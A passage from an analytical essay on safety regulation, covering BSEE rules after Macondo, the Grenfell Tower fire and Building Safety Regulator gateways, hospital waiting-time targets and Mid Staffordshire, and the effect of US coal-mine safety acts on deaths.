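Her objection about secrecy is strong, because outsiders cannot tell a careful safety case from one as careless as Nimrod's. Defenders reply that the regulator reads each safety case, and the Los Angeles Times reports that British officials do challenge companies' assumptions. Challenging them takes skilled staff, and a single engineer handling several hundred permits a year could not have done it. If the United States had adopted safety cases in 2009 without changing MMS, the main result might have been longer applications.

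### American rules since 2010

The government split MMS so that the same office no longer collected revenue and policed safety. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) now regulates safety. Interim rules soon required negative-pressure tests. Each company could decide how to run the test but had to submit its procedures and criteria for approval. The safety-management rule borrowed some principles from the safety case (Weaver, 2014, *The Role of the Regulator*). BSEE plans to update that rule, including its audit requirements (BSEE, 2025).

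In April 2016 BSEE issued a detailed rule on blowout preventers and well control, and in May 2019 it relaxed the rule. By then it had granted 1,700 waivers, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. So many waivers might mean the rule didn't fit the wells, or that BSEE granted requests as easily as MMS had over the cement plug. BSEE said its engineers had drawn on experience with the original rule when revising it, but the agency was also under orders to reduce burdens on industry.

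BSEE revised the rule again in August 2023 and proposed further changes in February 2026. In a letter to tribal nations, BSEE (2026) wrote that the proposal would change how companies report equipment failures, when they must begin to analyse them and what records they keep on independent inspectors. The operating requirements for blowout preventers would stay the same. The changes to paperwork could still affect safety, because companies need to learn from smaller failures, such as a leaking valve, and they hear about failures at other companies through the failure reports.

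By then the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, had questioned the terms of the whole debate. Their Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) found that people use "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently. The Regulatory Review explains the alternative, which asks whether a rule specifies means or ends, and whether it addresses one part of the problem (micro) or the whole of it (macro). Offshore examples of each type might be:

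| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Put the plug within 1,000 feet of the seabed | Make sure the cement controls the pressure |
| **Macro** | Write and follow a safety-management plan | Pay for all the harm that a spill causes |

The rule requiring a safety-management plan specifies means, as the plug rule does, but on a larger scale. People often call it performance-based, but a company can comply by planning and still have a blowout. MMS, supposedly a prescriptive regulator, had rules of both micro types for Macondo's cement, and neither prevented the blowout. The Board also warned that regulators can rarely measure how well any of these designs prevents catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare under all of them.

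## Building regulation and the Grenfell Tower fire

English building law in 2017 also combined ends and means, but it kept them in separate documents. The Building Regulations 2010 set the ends. For example, a building's outside walls had to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given its height, use and position. About 20 official guides, known as Approved Documents, described ways of meeting the regulations, and Approved Document B dealt with fire. Builders could meet the regulations in other ways. But under the Building Act 1984, a builder who had followed the guides could offer that as evidence of compliance, and a prosecutor could use any departure from them as evidence of a breach. So although the law was goal-based, a cautious builder had good reason to treat the guidance as binding.

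On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, got into the outside walls and spread around the building. It killed 72 people. During a recent refurbishment, contractors had covered the tower with panels of thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The public inquiry concluded in 2019 that the walls had not met the law's goal-based requirement to resist the spread of fire. The council's building inspectors had signed off the refurbishment.

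### The Hackitt review

The government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the HSE, to review the system. *Building a Safer Future* (Hackitt, 2018) concluded that four problems had together produced a "race to the bottom". Builders often did not read the regulations and guidance, or misunderstood them. Many cared most about working quickly and cheaply, and some used ambiguities in the guidance to game the system. It was unclear who was responsible for safety. Regulators often failed to enforce the rules, and the penalties were too small to deter anyone.

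Her map of the system shows how weak the checks were. A builder could choose between the council's inspectors and a private firm. If the council did not respond to a set of plans in time, they counted as approved. The builder did not have to follow the plans afterwards, and contractors often swapped in cheaper materials without recording the change, so the finished tower could differ from the safe design an inspector had approved.

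Hackitt also argued against detailed rules. She wrote that people rely too heavily on a totally prescriptive system, and that it discourages them from taking responsibility for their decisions. Guidance also lags behind new materials, which leaves room for gaming the rules. In her view, the Approved Documents had accumulated until many builders mistook them for a prescriptive code. She wanted the government to state the required outcomes and the builder to decide which layers of protection a particular tower needed, then justify that choice to a stronger regulator.

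This is a version of the displacement claim, but her own findings only partly support it. People who never read the guidance can't have relied on it too much, and precise rules would give firms less ambiguity to exploit. Her best evidence for the alternative came from building sites, where regulations first made in 1994 give named clients, designers and contractors duties to protect workers. Site deaths fell as the industry adapted to those duties. But the HSE enforced the duties, and other things also changed, so the fall doesn't show that flexibility made sites safer.

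She complained of poor records, not too much paperwork. She asked for a digital file on every tall block, a safety case for each occupied one, and a requirement to get the regulator's permission for major changes to approved plans. In July 2025 she told peers that after the fire nobody knew how many high-rise buildings England had, or how many had the same cladding (House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). A register of buildings and their materials would have provided both figures quickly.

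### The case for a ban

Many people thought Hackitt had drawn the wrong lesson. Construction Management's *Hackitt slams 'race to bottom' on building safety* reports that she did not recommend a ban on flammable cladding, although architects, construction firms and survivors had called for one. She said the problem was "most definitely not just a question of the specification of cladding systems". The Local Government Association, which represents councils, called the omission disappointing. *Final Hackitt report calls for new regulatory body*, in Inside Housing, a trade magazine that was campaigning for a ban, quotes the association as also wanting to outlaw "desktop studies". In these studies, an expert uses the results of earlier fire tests to estimate how an untested combination of materials would burn.

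A desktop study is almost pure safety judgment, since it relies on expertise to decide a case that no test has covered. The association thought the use and misuse of these studies had been central to the problem. How well such judgment protects people depends heavily on who employs the expert, and a firm that wanted to use a cheap panel could pay for the study, much as the factories in Gujarat paid for their own audits.

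The government banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall from December 2018. Inside Housing reports that Hackitt said she would support a ban, so she and the campaigners disagreed less about the ban itself than about whether it was the main remedy.

A ban has clear advantages for this hazard. The danger of plastic in a tall building's walls is well understood and varies little from one tower to the next, which is when a precise rule should work best. An inspector can ask for a panel's fire classification without having to decide what "adequately" means. The ban also settled a dispute over the existing guidance, which already required some materials in tall walls to be of limited combustibility. Firms claimed that this wording covered insulation but not the core of a cladding panel, and pointed to a weaker standard for the panel's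 surface, although an aluminium face can do well in a surface test whatever is behind it.

But a ban on combustible walls does not address fire doors or smoke in the stairwell, and an 18-metre threshold gives developers a reason to build just below it. The ban also relies on honest product tests, which the public inquiry found England did not have.

### What the inquiry found

In its 1,700-page final report, published in September 2024, the inquiry accused the firms and public bodies involved of a "merry-go-round of buck passing", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's summary, *The Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report and its potential impact* (2024). The inquiry found that Approved Document B was poorly worded, contained too little information about designing for fire safety, and was liable to mislead designers into thinking that following it was enough to comply with the regulations.

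The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" by the makers of the cladding and insulation, who deliberately and persistently manipulated tests and concealed the dangers of their products. Celotex, which supplied most of the insulation, had passed a large fire test with the help of fire-resistant boards that its marketing did not mention. The bodies that certified the products did not examine the manufacturers' claims properly and had a commercial interest in keeping the manufacturers as customers. Building inspectors often saw themselves as almost part of the design team.

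The inquiry also criticised the government. In 2001 officials had arranged a test in which panels like those later used at Grenfell burned violently, but they neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. After a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower, killed six people in 2009, a coroner asked for a review of Approved Document B, but the department was slow to act. The inquiry blamed ministers' drive to cut regulation, which it said had led the department to ignore or delay "even matters affecting the safety of life". The government accepted all the inquiry's findings in its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report government response*. Of the inquiry's 58 recommendations, 37 were for the government.

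The Grenfell inquiry, like other inquiries, examined only a case that ended in disaster. But it had unusually good evidence, including internal emails and test records, and its findings about dishonesty do not rely on hindsight.

### How much box-ticking explains

Box-ticking explains part of what happened at Grenfell. Designers who believed that guidance could substitute for the law had little reason to ask how the whole wall would behave in a fire. Certificates passed from manufacturer to architect to inspector, and each could cite one without knowing whether the wall was safe. This happened under a goal-based law, much as it did with Norway's ships and the Nimrod.

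However, Hackitt reported in the interim version of *Building a Safer Future* (December 2017) that government tests after the fire had revealed widespread use of panels that did not meet the guidance's limits on combustibility. Many of the towers with these panels would have been safer if builders had followed the guidance as the government understood it. The builders either did not follow the rules closely enough or followed the wrong ones.

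The people following the guidance may also have had little judgment for it to displace. According to the inquiry, those who designed and built the refurbishment were often inexperienced or unqualified and did not understand the regulations or the guidance. An article in the journal of RICS, the surveyors' professional body, similarly attributed most of the failings to incompetence and some to dishonesty. Telling such people to think for themselves would not have helped unless somebody trained or replaced them. Hackitt accepted this, and wrote that an outcomes-based system depends more on competence than a prescriptive one does.

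When Hackitt asked people in the industry how the disaster could have happened, they told her they had known the system was broken. She asked why they had not spoken up, and some answered that it wasn't their job. Their silence may count as displacement, but commercial pressure and divided responsibility explain it better than the length of the guidance does.

Approved Document B probably made the fire more likely because it was unclear and out of date. That is a reason to improve the guidance, but it is only weak evidence about how prescriptive guidance should be. The dishonesty and the lack of independent checks look like the larger causes, because they would have undermined prescriptive and flexible rules alike.

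### The gateways

The Building Safety Act 2022 put most of Hackitt's framework into law. It created the Building Safety Regulator, at first within the HSE, to oversee residential buildings of at least 18 metres or seven storeys. Developers of these buildings can no longer choose who inspects their work, and each project must pass three gateways, which Hackitt described to the peers. At Gateway 1 the developer tells the regulator what it plans to build. At Gateway 2 it shows the design and the thinking behind its fire and structural safety, and work cannot start until the regulator approves. At Gateway 3 it shows that it built what it said it would, or explains why any changes are safe, before anyone moves in.

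Gateway 2 decisions soon fell behind schedule. The regulator aims to decide within 12 weeks, but Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions* gives an average wait of 36 weeks in July 2025, and its *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes but misses forecasts* gives a median of 25 weeks for the same month. Both figures can be right, since a few very slow cases raise an average much more than a median.

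The regulator and developers blamed each other. In Apps's interview *'Assure yourself, and you will have a much easier time assuring us'*, the regulator's deputy director, Tim Galloway, discussed figures showing that it approved only 31 percent of applications. It sent back 44 percent as incomplete, and the other 25 percent were withdrawn or rejected. Some applicants had not shown that the foundations would hold the building up. One applicant's own analysis showed that its smoke-control plan would have put smoke into the escape routes. Others wanted to replace dangerous cladding but could not show that the new cladding was any less combustible.

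Some of the 44 percent may reflect box-ticking by the regulator. But Galloway said that when his staff asked for missing information, they sometimes found that the applicant did not have it either. In those cases, the request showed that nobody had thought the issue through. Galloway has an interest in defending his agency, and nobody independent seems to have checked a sample of the returned applications to see how many lacked a calculation and how many only lacked a document.

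Developers, meanwhile, asked for more prescription. Lord Best told Hackitt that they complained of vague messages from the regulator and wanted to know precisely what it required. Another peer passed on complaints that different teams gave conflicting advice. The request makes sense for a firm that has to finance a tower, because a wrong guess about what an unclear standard requires delays the project by months. It is still the opposite of what critics of detailed rules would predict.

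Hackitt agreed that more guidance would help, but said the industry had always had plenty of guidance and often did not follow it. The new law made builders responsible for safety, and she thought they should help to write the guidance on what was good enough. That would draw on their expertise, but it would also give a say to an industry she had accused of racing to the bottom. She blamed much of the delay on design-and-build contracts, under which contractors finish the design while they build and so have little to submit at Gateway 2. She supported approval in stages, which the regulator was already discussing, provided that nothing important waited until Gateway 3, when mistakes are very expensive to fix.

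She also suggested using more standard designs, which builders could reuse once the regulator had approved them. This is close to Kaplow's argument for rules, since the cost of working out what is safe would be spread over many towers. It would also restore some of the predictability that developers wanted from prescription, without requiring every tower to be the same.

In December 2025 the Lords committee welcomed the closer scrutiny of buildings but called the delays "unacceptable" (Tuahene, 2025, *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*). It wanted clearer guidance and recommended removing smaller works from the process (The Construction Index, 2025, *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee*). By then the regulator had set up a central unit for new buildings and begun sending applications to outside experts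 in batches. It made more than 700 decisions in the last quarter of 2025, up from just over 200 in the first.

By the summer of 2026 the Building Safety Regulator was approving 91 percent of Gateway 2 applications for new buildings, up from 39 percent in August 2025, and taking 22 weeks, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications*. It approved 85 percent of applications for repairs to the outside of existing blocks and 77 percent for refurbishment inside them. Applicants may have learned what the regulator wants, as one refurbishment company told Hackitt it had. The regulator may also have become easier to satisfy, since an agency under pressure over waiting times can shorten them by checking less. Its acting chief executive, Charlie Pugsley, says it will never do that. The approval rate would rise in either case, so the test is whether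 independent engineers who re-examine approved designs find fewer faults.

Gateway 3 may be the next bottleneck. Its decisions should take eight weeks, but 55 of the 158 applications submitted in 2025 took more than three months, and the longest wait was 550 days (Tuahene, 2026, *Thousands of new homes left unoccupied due to building safety approval backlog*). The law firm Irwin Mitchell, which obtained the figures, counted 5,594 finished homes left empty by the delays. That count is hard to reconcile with Inside Housing's later report that no new buildings had yet reached Gateway 3 and that most decisions concerned work inside existing blocks.

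Delays in approving building work raise costs and hold up new homes, and they also leave residents at risk when the work is to repair dangerous cladding. Loc (2026) reports in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* that approvals for cladding repairs were taking 33 weeks in October 2026, and that the number of blocks officials were monitoring had risen by 12 percent since January to 4,697. Some of that rise may come from officials finding more unsafe blocks.

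As a rough calculation, suppose new cladding lasts 30 years and a botched repair leaves residents in as much danger as before. Waiting 33 weeks for a check then reduces the total danger if the check prevents a botched repair in more than about one project in 50. For a 12-week wait, the threshold is about one in 130. Given what Galloway described, the checks could plausibly meet either threshold, but every unnecessary week still exposes people to a known hazard. The calculation leaves out the costs to residents and insurers. Simmons (2026) complains in *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims* that the delays hold up repairs to damaged buildings and add to the bills for temporary housing and lost rent.

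The government's new Building Safety Bill would put more pressure on owners to fix unsafe blocks and make it easier for them to recover the cost from others. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect some of the biggest practical causes of delay to remain.

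## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals and the Mid Staffordshire scandal

A regulator with 12 weeks to decide an application can meet the deadline by checking less, and English hospitals have faced a similar temptation with waiting-time targets since 2000. A waiting-time target partly resembles goal-based regulation, because it limits how long a patient may wait and leaves the hospital to work out how to meet that limit. It is also as easy to check as the height of a guardrail, if the hospital's recorded times can be trusted.

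### Stars and sanctions

From 2001 the government published a yearly rating of zero to three stars for each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals for the National Health Service, or NHS). The rating combined about 50 measures into a single score, and a small set of "key targets" counted most (Bevan and Hood 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). Managers of badly rated trusts faced public embarrassment and could lose their jobs, while highly rated trusts got lighter oversight and more financial freedom. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror" and compare it with the production targets of Soviet factories.

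One target required emergency departments to discharge, admit or transfer patients within four hours of arrival. Another set a maximum wait for planned treatment in hospital, which fell in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in December 2005.

Recorded waiting times in England fell sharply. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. By March 2003 almost no patient in England had waited over a year for planned admission, compared with 10 percent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. None of those three governments used star ratings.

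Ambulance services show how much the sanctions mattered. Since 1996 they had been supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. The same target began to count towards their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent. The improvement came from faster ambulances, altered records or, in some places, both.

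### How to read a spike

The number of ambulance calls should fall gradually as response times get longer than the most common ones. Suppose a service records 60 calls that took six to seven minutes and 30 that took nine to ten. It should then have about 50 calls between seven and eight minutes and 40 between eight and nine. If the records instead show 80 and 10, about 30 calls seem to have been moved under the eight-minute target. Rewritten times are a more likely explanation than faster driving, which would have shortened the nine-minute journeys too. Crews driving in traffic also cannot aim to arrive in seven minutes and 59 seconds. Bevan and Hood show a spike of this kind and report that inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" at a third of ambulance trusts.

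A spike in emergency-department times is harder to interpret, because doctors and nurses can see the clock and hurry. NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary of research on 15 million visits between 2011 and 2013, reports that a visit was 2.5 times more likely to end in the last ten minutes before the four-hour mark than in any other ten-minute window. Hospitals had bought software and hired staff to warn doctors when a patient was close to the limit. The spike could come from false times, patients who really did leave sooner, or both.

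Patient surveys are a useful check on the hospitals' figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 percent of emergency patients left the emergency department within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a national survey said they had. The survey figure was up from 69 percent two years earlier, so patients had noticed an improvement. Patients misjudge time and may start counting at a different moment from the hospital, but 19 points is a large gap to explain that way.

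Hospitals could also meet a target without falsifying anything. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured their performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work would predict this kind of gaming.

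Nobody knows how common gaming was, because no one systematically audited the figures. In 2002, auditors made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of organisations gamed their targets, from 7 to 33 percent depending on the study. They also cite research that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care, and they warn that a three-star trust could contain "a scandalously poor clinical service".

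### Stafford Hospital

The best-known scandal of the period happened mostly between 2005 and 2009 at Stafford Hospital, which the Mid Staffordshire trust ran. Relatives described patients who lay in soiled sheets, got no help to reach the toilet, and could not reach the food and drink staff left for them. In the emergency department, receptionists with no clinical training judged how urgently new arrivals needed care.

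The Healthcare Commission, which then regulated English hospitals, investigated in 2008 and published its report in March 2009. It found too few nurses, too few senior doctors in the emergency department, and nurses who did not know how to use the heart monitors. It also found that doctors had left seriously ill patients to treat people with minor complaints who were about to breach the four-hour limit, and that staff had rushed some patients to an understaffed assessment unit. This is unusually direct evidence for the displacement claim, because without the target the doctors would have treated the sickest patients first.

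But the target was only one of the pressures on the trust. In 2006–07 it set out to save £10 million, about 8 percent of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts. It was also applying to become a foundation trust, a status that brought more independence from the government and required healthy finances. It gained that status in February 2008, shortly before the Commission began investigating.

Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries. The first reported in 2010 on the care itself, and the second reported in 2013 on why the bodies overseeing the hospital had not acted. He concluded that the care failed partly because the trust's board put waiting targets, balanced books and foundation status ahead of care, and he described a culture focused on "doing the system's business". The board was too easily reassured by good news and outside approval, discounted complaints, and blamed the hospital's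 high death rate on how clerks had coded patients' illnesses. The outside bodies tended to assume that one of the others was watching, as the three organisations responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had done.

In 2013 the nursing regulator struck off two former senior nurses in the hospital's emergency department for falsifying patients' recorded times to hide breaches of the waiting-time target.

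Every emergency department in England had the same target, and most did not treat patients this way, so the target can't be the whole explanation. The staff cuts probably made the target much more dangerous. A department with enough doctors can see a man with a sprained wrist at three hours and 50 minutes without taking anyone away from a heart attack, but one with too few has to choose between the two patients. Francis did not conclude that hospitals had too many rules. His 290 recommendations included basic standards that hospitals must always meet, with prosecution where a breach killed or seriously harmed a patient, and a legal duty to tell patients when their care had hurt them.

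Newspapers often report that between 400 and 1,200 patients died needlessly at Stafford. The range comes from comparing the hospital's deaths over three years with the number expected at an average hospital treating similar patients. Deaths above the expected number may reflect bad care, but they may also reflect chance, or patients who were sicker than their records showed. If a clerk records a patient's broken hip but leaves out her heart failure, the expected number of deaths will be too low. Francis took statistical advice and concluded that it would be misleading to infer any particular number of needless deaths from these figures. Care as bad as the witnesses described very probably shortened some lives, but nobody has established how many.

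The death rates were still a useful warning, since they helped prompt the investigation. According to a report by Dr Foster, a company that analysed hospital data, published data had helped to expose Stafford, while an obsession with targets encouraged hospitals to hide problems (the report is summarised in the trade magazine National Health Executive). Hospital managers are less tempted to manipulate a figure that prompts someone to visit than one that decides whether they keep their jobs.

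### England compared with Scotland

Stafford shows what could happen under the targets, but finding out what usually happened requires comparing many hospitals. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999, when Scotland gained control of its own and chose not to adopt England's sanctions. The paper measures how waits and other outcomes changed in England between the late 1990s and 2000 to 2004, then subtracts the change in Scotland over the same period.

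Waits for planned treatment fell by 13 days on average relative to Scotland, and by 55 days at the 90th percentile, the wait that only a tenth of cases exceed. The shortest waits grew by only about a day. Planned admissions rose by 11 percent. Propper and colleagues found no sign that hospitals admitted fewer emergency patients or discharged people sooner to achieve this.

Death rates did not rise either. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from a base of about 1.7 percent, and after heart attacks it fell by 2.1 points, from a base of about 16 percent. The waiting-list targets probably did not cause these falls, since people having heart attacks do not join a waiting list. Admitting more planned patients, who rarely die, also lowers the overall death rate without saving anyone. The study is better evidence that the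 targets did no widespread harm than that they saved lives.

Within England, the researchers compared hospitals by the share of their waiting patients who would breach the limit unless treated that quarter. For each extra percentage point, a typical hospital admitted about 40 more patients a quarter. It also took 14 more off the list altogether and suspended eight more, so their waiting time stopped counting. Greater pressure had no detectable effect on death rates. Propper and colleagues think these removals were either sensible management of the list or too few to matter. But they concede that their measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, and so would miss anyone wrongly taken off the list and never treated.

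### The four-hour target and deaths

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for the harms that critics had predicted from the emergency target, using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England between 2003 and 2006. They checked whether trusts had taken effort away from unmeasured work or kept records that made performance look better than it was. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the predicted harms. Stafford was one of the 155, and the study period included some of its bad years, so a study of all trusts together can evidently miss serious harm at one.

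*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) later found that the target saved lives. The researchers had no records from before the target, so they estimated its effect from the spike in departures just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients leaving before three hours and after about six hours 40 minutes, where they assumed the target made little difference, and extended the curve across the gap. They used the difference between the curve and the real numbers to estimate how many patients left before four hours because of the target.

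Patients who left before four hours because of the target were often sicker than those who would have left by then anyway, so adding them to the group would by itself raise its death rate. The researchers calculated the death rate this would produce and compared it with the actual one. For the patients it affected, the target cut time in the department by 21 minutes and mortality by 14 percent. Doctors also treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them. On VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their work, the researchers report that the groups of patients with the largest cuts in waiting also had the largest falls in mortality, but that larger rises in admissions were not associated with larger falls. They describe this evidence as suggestive, not causal.

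The result depends on two assumptions that nobody can fully check. The first is that doctors did not choose which patients to hurry in a way that made the target look successful. The researchers tested this by comparing the ages of hurried patients and those left waiting, and found little difference. The second is that the target took no time away from patients who left within three hours. On average, only 33 patients arrived at a hospital in any four-hour period, which limits how much doctors could shift their attention, but if they did neglect the quicker cases, the study would miss the harm.

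This evidence is awkward for critics of rules. The target overrode emergency doctors' expert judgment about who could safely wait, yet patients seem to have done better on average as a result. A doctor who admits someone at three hours and 55 minutes to avoid a breach may be thinking only of the target, but the patient still gets a bed sooner. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the spike that looks like gaming.

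A target can save lives on average even if it causes many deaths at a few hospitals. Suppose it prevents ten deaths a year at each of 145 hospitals and causes 40 a year at each of five others, for a net saving of 1,250 lives a year. An inquiry into the five would correctly find 200 deaths a year and might well blame the target, while a national study would correctly find that the target saves lives overall. Abolishing the target would be a mistake, but so would leaving the five hospitals alone because of the average. The sensible response is to identify the five, but recorded waiting times will not help much, since those hospitals may be meeting the target.

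### Later evidence and the new rankings

Later studies have had mixed results. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* describes a study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018. The study found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arriving. Patients who wait longest may be sicker in ways the data do not capture, but the result fits the finding that shorter waits save lives.

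However, OHE, a British health-economics research organisation, reports a 2018 study of 161 English trusts in which those with shorter average waits had more patients return after discharge. The researchers suspect that some hospitals freed beds by sending people home too early. That conflicts with Propper and colleagues' finding that length of stay did not change, though their data covered an earlier period. A correlation across trusts also can't establish cause, since hospitals with fast turnover may differ from slower ones in many other ways.

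The government cut the emergency target from 98 to 95 percent of patients in November 2010. English hospitals as a whole last met it in 2015, and the goal for March 2026 was only 78 percent. Rankings returned in September 2025, when NHS England, which runs the service, began publishing league tables that sort trusts into bands by waiting times, finances and other measures. Trusts at the top get more freedom, and managers whose trusts keep doing badly can lose pay. The old star ratings came out once a year, but the new tables come out every quarter, which gives managers more occasions to look for a quick fix.

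Two features of the current system resemble the conditions at Stafford. A trust running a deficit generally cannot reach the top bands, however good its care, so managers may again have reason to cut nurses, this time to protect a ranking. The government is also bringing back foundation status as a reward for trusts that perform well.

Bevan and Hood proposed making such a system harder to game by auditing the data behind the ratings, making it less predictable when and how officials check, and having more visits in person. They thought distressed staff at a troubled hospital would often tip off an inspector about problems that did not show up in any statistic. In Gujarat, the auditors who measured factories' emissions reported more honestly under reforms that included a second team remeasuring a random sample of chimneys. Someone could similarly check a random sample of emergency waits by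 asking patients what time they left.

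## Whether prescriptive rules cut deaths in mining and other hazardous work

The record on American coal mining is much longer than the one on hospital targets. The government has counted the deaths for every year since 1900, and Congress has changed the safety rules several times since then. Defenders of detailed rules rely heavily on this record, with good reason.

In 1968, 267 of the 73,000 underground coal miners in the United States died at work. *The Road to Zero* (Mark, 2024), a history of roof falls by an engineer at the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine inspectorate, notes that this rate, 3.7 per thousand, was not far below the 4.7 per thousand American military personnel killed in action that year, at the height of the Vietnam War. Coal mining as a whole, including surface mines, had 1.33 deaths per million hours worked in 1968, according to *Injury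 Experience in Coal Mining, 1969* (Moyer and McNair, 1973), a Bureau of Mines report. The rate calculated from MSHA figures was about 1.0 in 1970, 0.29 in 1980 and 0.20 in 2000. It averaged about 0.08 between 2021 and 2025.

A miner who worked 2,000 hours a year for 30 years would have about a 6 percent chance of dying on the job at the 1970 rate and a half-percent chance at the recent rate.

### The Acts of 1952, 1969 and 1977

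Congress passed the 1952 Act after an explosion killed 119 men in an Illinois mine. Henderson (1976), in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining*, describes its terms. It covered only mines with more than 14 people underground. Its rules on explosions were precise: soft-coal mines had to supply at least 6,000 cubic feet of fresh air a minute at each working place and test for methane on a set schedule. Roofs had only to be "adequately" supported. Inspectors had to order people out if they saw an imminent danger of explosion, fire, flood or an accident to the vehicles carrying miners, but not of a roof fall, although roof falls caused about half of all deaths underground.

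The 1969 Act followed an explosion that killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia. It required four inspections a year at every underground mine and two at every surface mine, according to MSHA's *Federal Coal Mine and Safety Act of 1969*. The Act also made fines compulsory for all violations and required each underground mine to follow a government-approved roof-control plan. The 1977 Act brought metal and stone mines under the same law as coal and moved the inspection agency to the Department of Labor.

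The yearly counts in MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* give these averages:

| Years | Coal miners killed | Deaths per 1,000 miners a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–52, before the 1952 Act took hold | 3,560 | 1.54 |
| 1953–57 | 2,203 | 1.56 |
| 1965–69, before the 1969 Act | 1,228 | 1.75 |
| 1973–77 | 700 | 0.69 |
| 1978–82, after the 1977 Act | 658 | 0.52 |
| 2021–25 | 49 | 0.15 |

Deaths fell by more than a third after the 1952 Act, but only because the industry employed fewer miners, and the risk to each miner did not fall. After 1969, yearly deaths fell even though the workforce grew, from 260 deaths among about 144,000 workers in 1970 to 144 deaths among 260,000 in 1979.

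It is harder to credit the 1977 Act with cutting deaths. The death rate in coal mining was already falling when the Act passed, and it fell more slowly afterwards. The Cato Institute argues that no reliable evidence shows the Act made mines safer, and the coal figures do not contradict this. The Act may have done more in metal and stone mining, which it put under stricter law. According to the CDC, death rates there had risen before 1977 and dropped substantially afterwards.

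Congress tends to legislate after disasters, so the years before an Act are often unusually bad, and some improvement would follow even without the law. That explains part of the fall in the death rate from 1968, but the rate has never returned to near its 1960s level.

### Law, machines and surface mining

Other changes may have saved these lives. Mining moved from underground to the surface, machines replaced men at the coal face, and small mines closed.

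The shift from underground to surface mining cannot explain much of the fall in the death rate. Moyer and McNair give 0.95 deaths per million hours in underground mines in 1969, 0.63 in surface strip mines and 0.85 overall. If every miner had moved to a strip mine at the 1969 rates, the overall rate would have fallen to 0.63. The actual rate in 1980 was less than half that. To account for the shift, Weeks and Fox (1983), in *Fatality rates and regulatory policies in bituminous coal mining, United States, 1959-1981*, tracked the two kinds of mine separately. In the 11 years before the 1969 Act, death rates changed little underground and rose at the surface. After the Act, both fell. Both rose again from 1979 into 1982, which Weeks and Fox took as a warning against relaxing the rules.

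Machines and better equipment are a more serious alternative explanation for the drop in deaths, but they had been spreading for years without much effect on roof falls, the main cause of death. *Safety Gains Marred by Massive Fire and Explosion in 1968*, a trade history, reports that by 1961 miners dug more than 60 percent of output under roofs secured with steel bolts. Yet Mark finds that a miner's risk of dying in a roof fall barely changed from 1948 to 1968, then fell 75 percent in the following decade.

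Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, tested the laws with an interrupted time series, which fits the trend in the death rate before a law and checks whether the rate shifted afterwards. Gradual changes such as mechanization are mostly part of the trend, so they are not mistaken for effects of the law. The paper found that the laws of 1941 and 1969 significantly reduced the death rate, but did not find this for the 1952 law. The method cannot separate the effect of the 1969 law from the effects of anything else that changed suddenly around then, such as the industry's alarm after Farmington.

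Alarm did play a part. The death rate hit a record low in 1969, before the Act took effect. The rate in the Act's first year was about the same, excluding the 38 men killed in a Kentucky explosion on 30 December 1970. Mark reports that government investigators found that two inspection districts had made only about a quarter of their required visits in 1970. Meanwhile, companies were acting on their own, and by 1973 they used about 40 percent more roof bolts per ton of coal.

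Henderson, who thought the economic case for safety laws was weak, found that the 1969 Act had no effect on deaths. But his data ended in 1973 and covered only four years under the Act. By MSHA's counts, the death rate in 1973 was about half its 1965–69 level, and it kept falling afterwards. Henderson also found that the Act closed many small mines and raised the price of coal. The closures eliminated jobs, but they probably also saved lives, since small mines accounted for 10 percent of underground hours in 1968 but 31 percent of deaths from roof falls.

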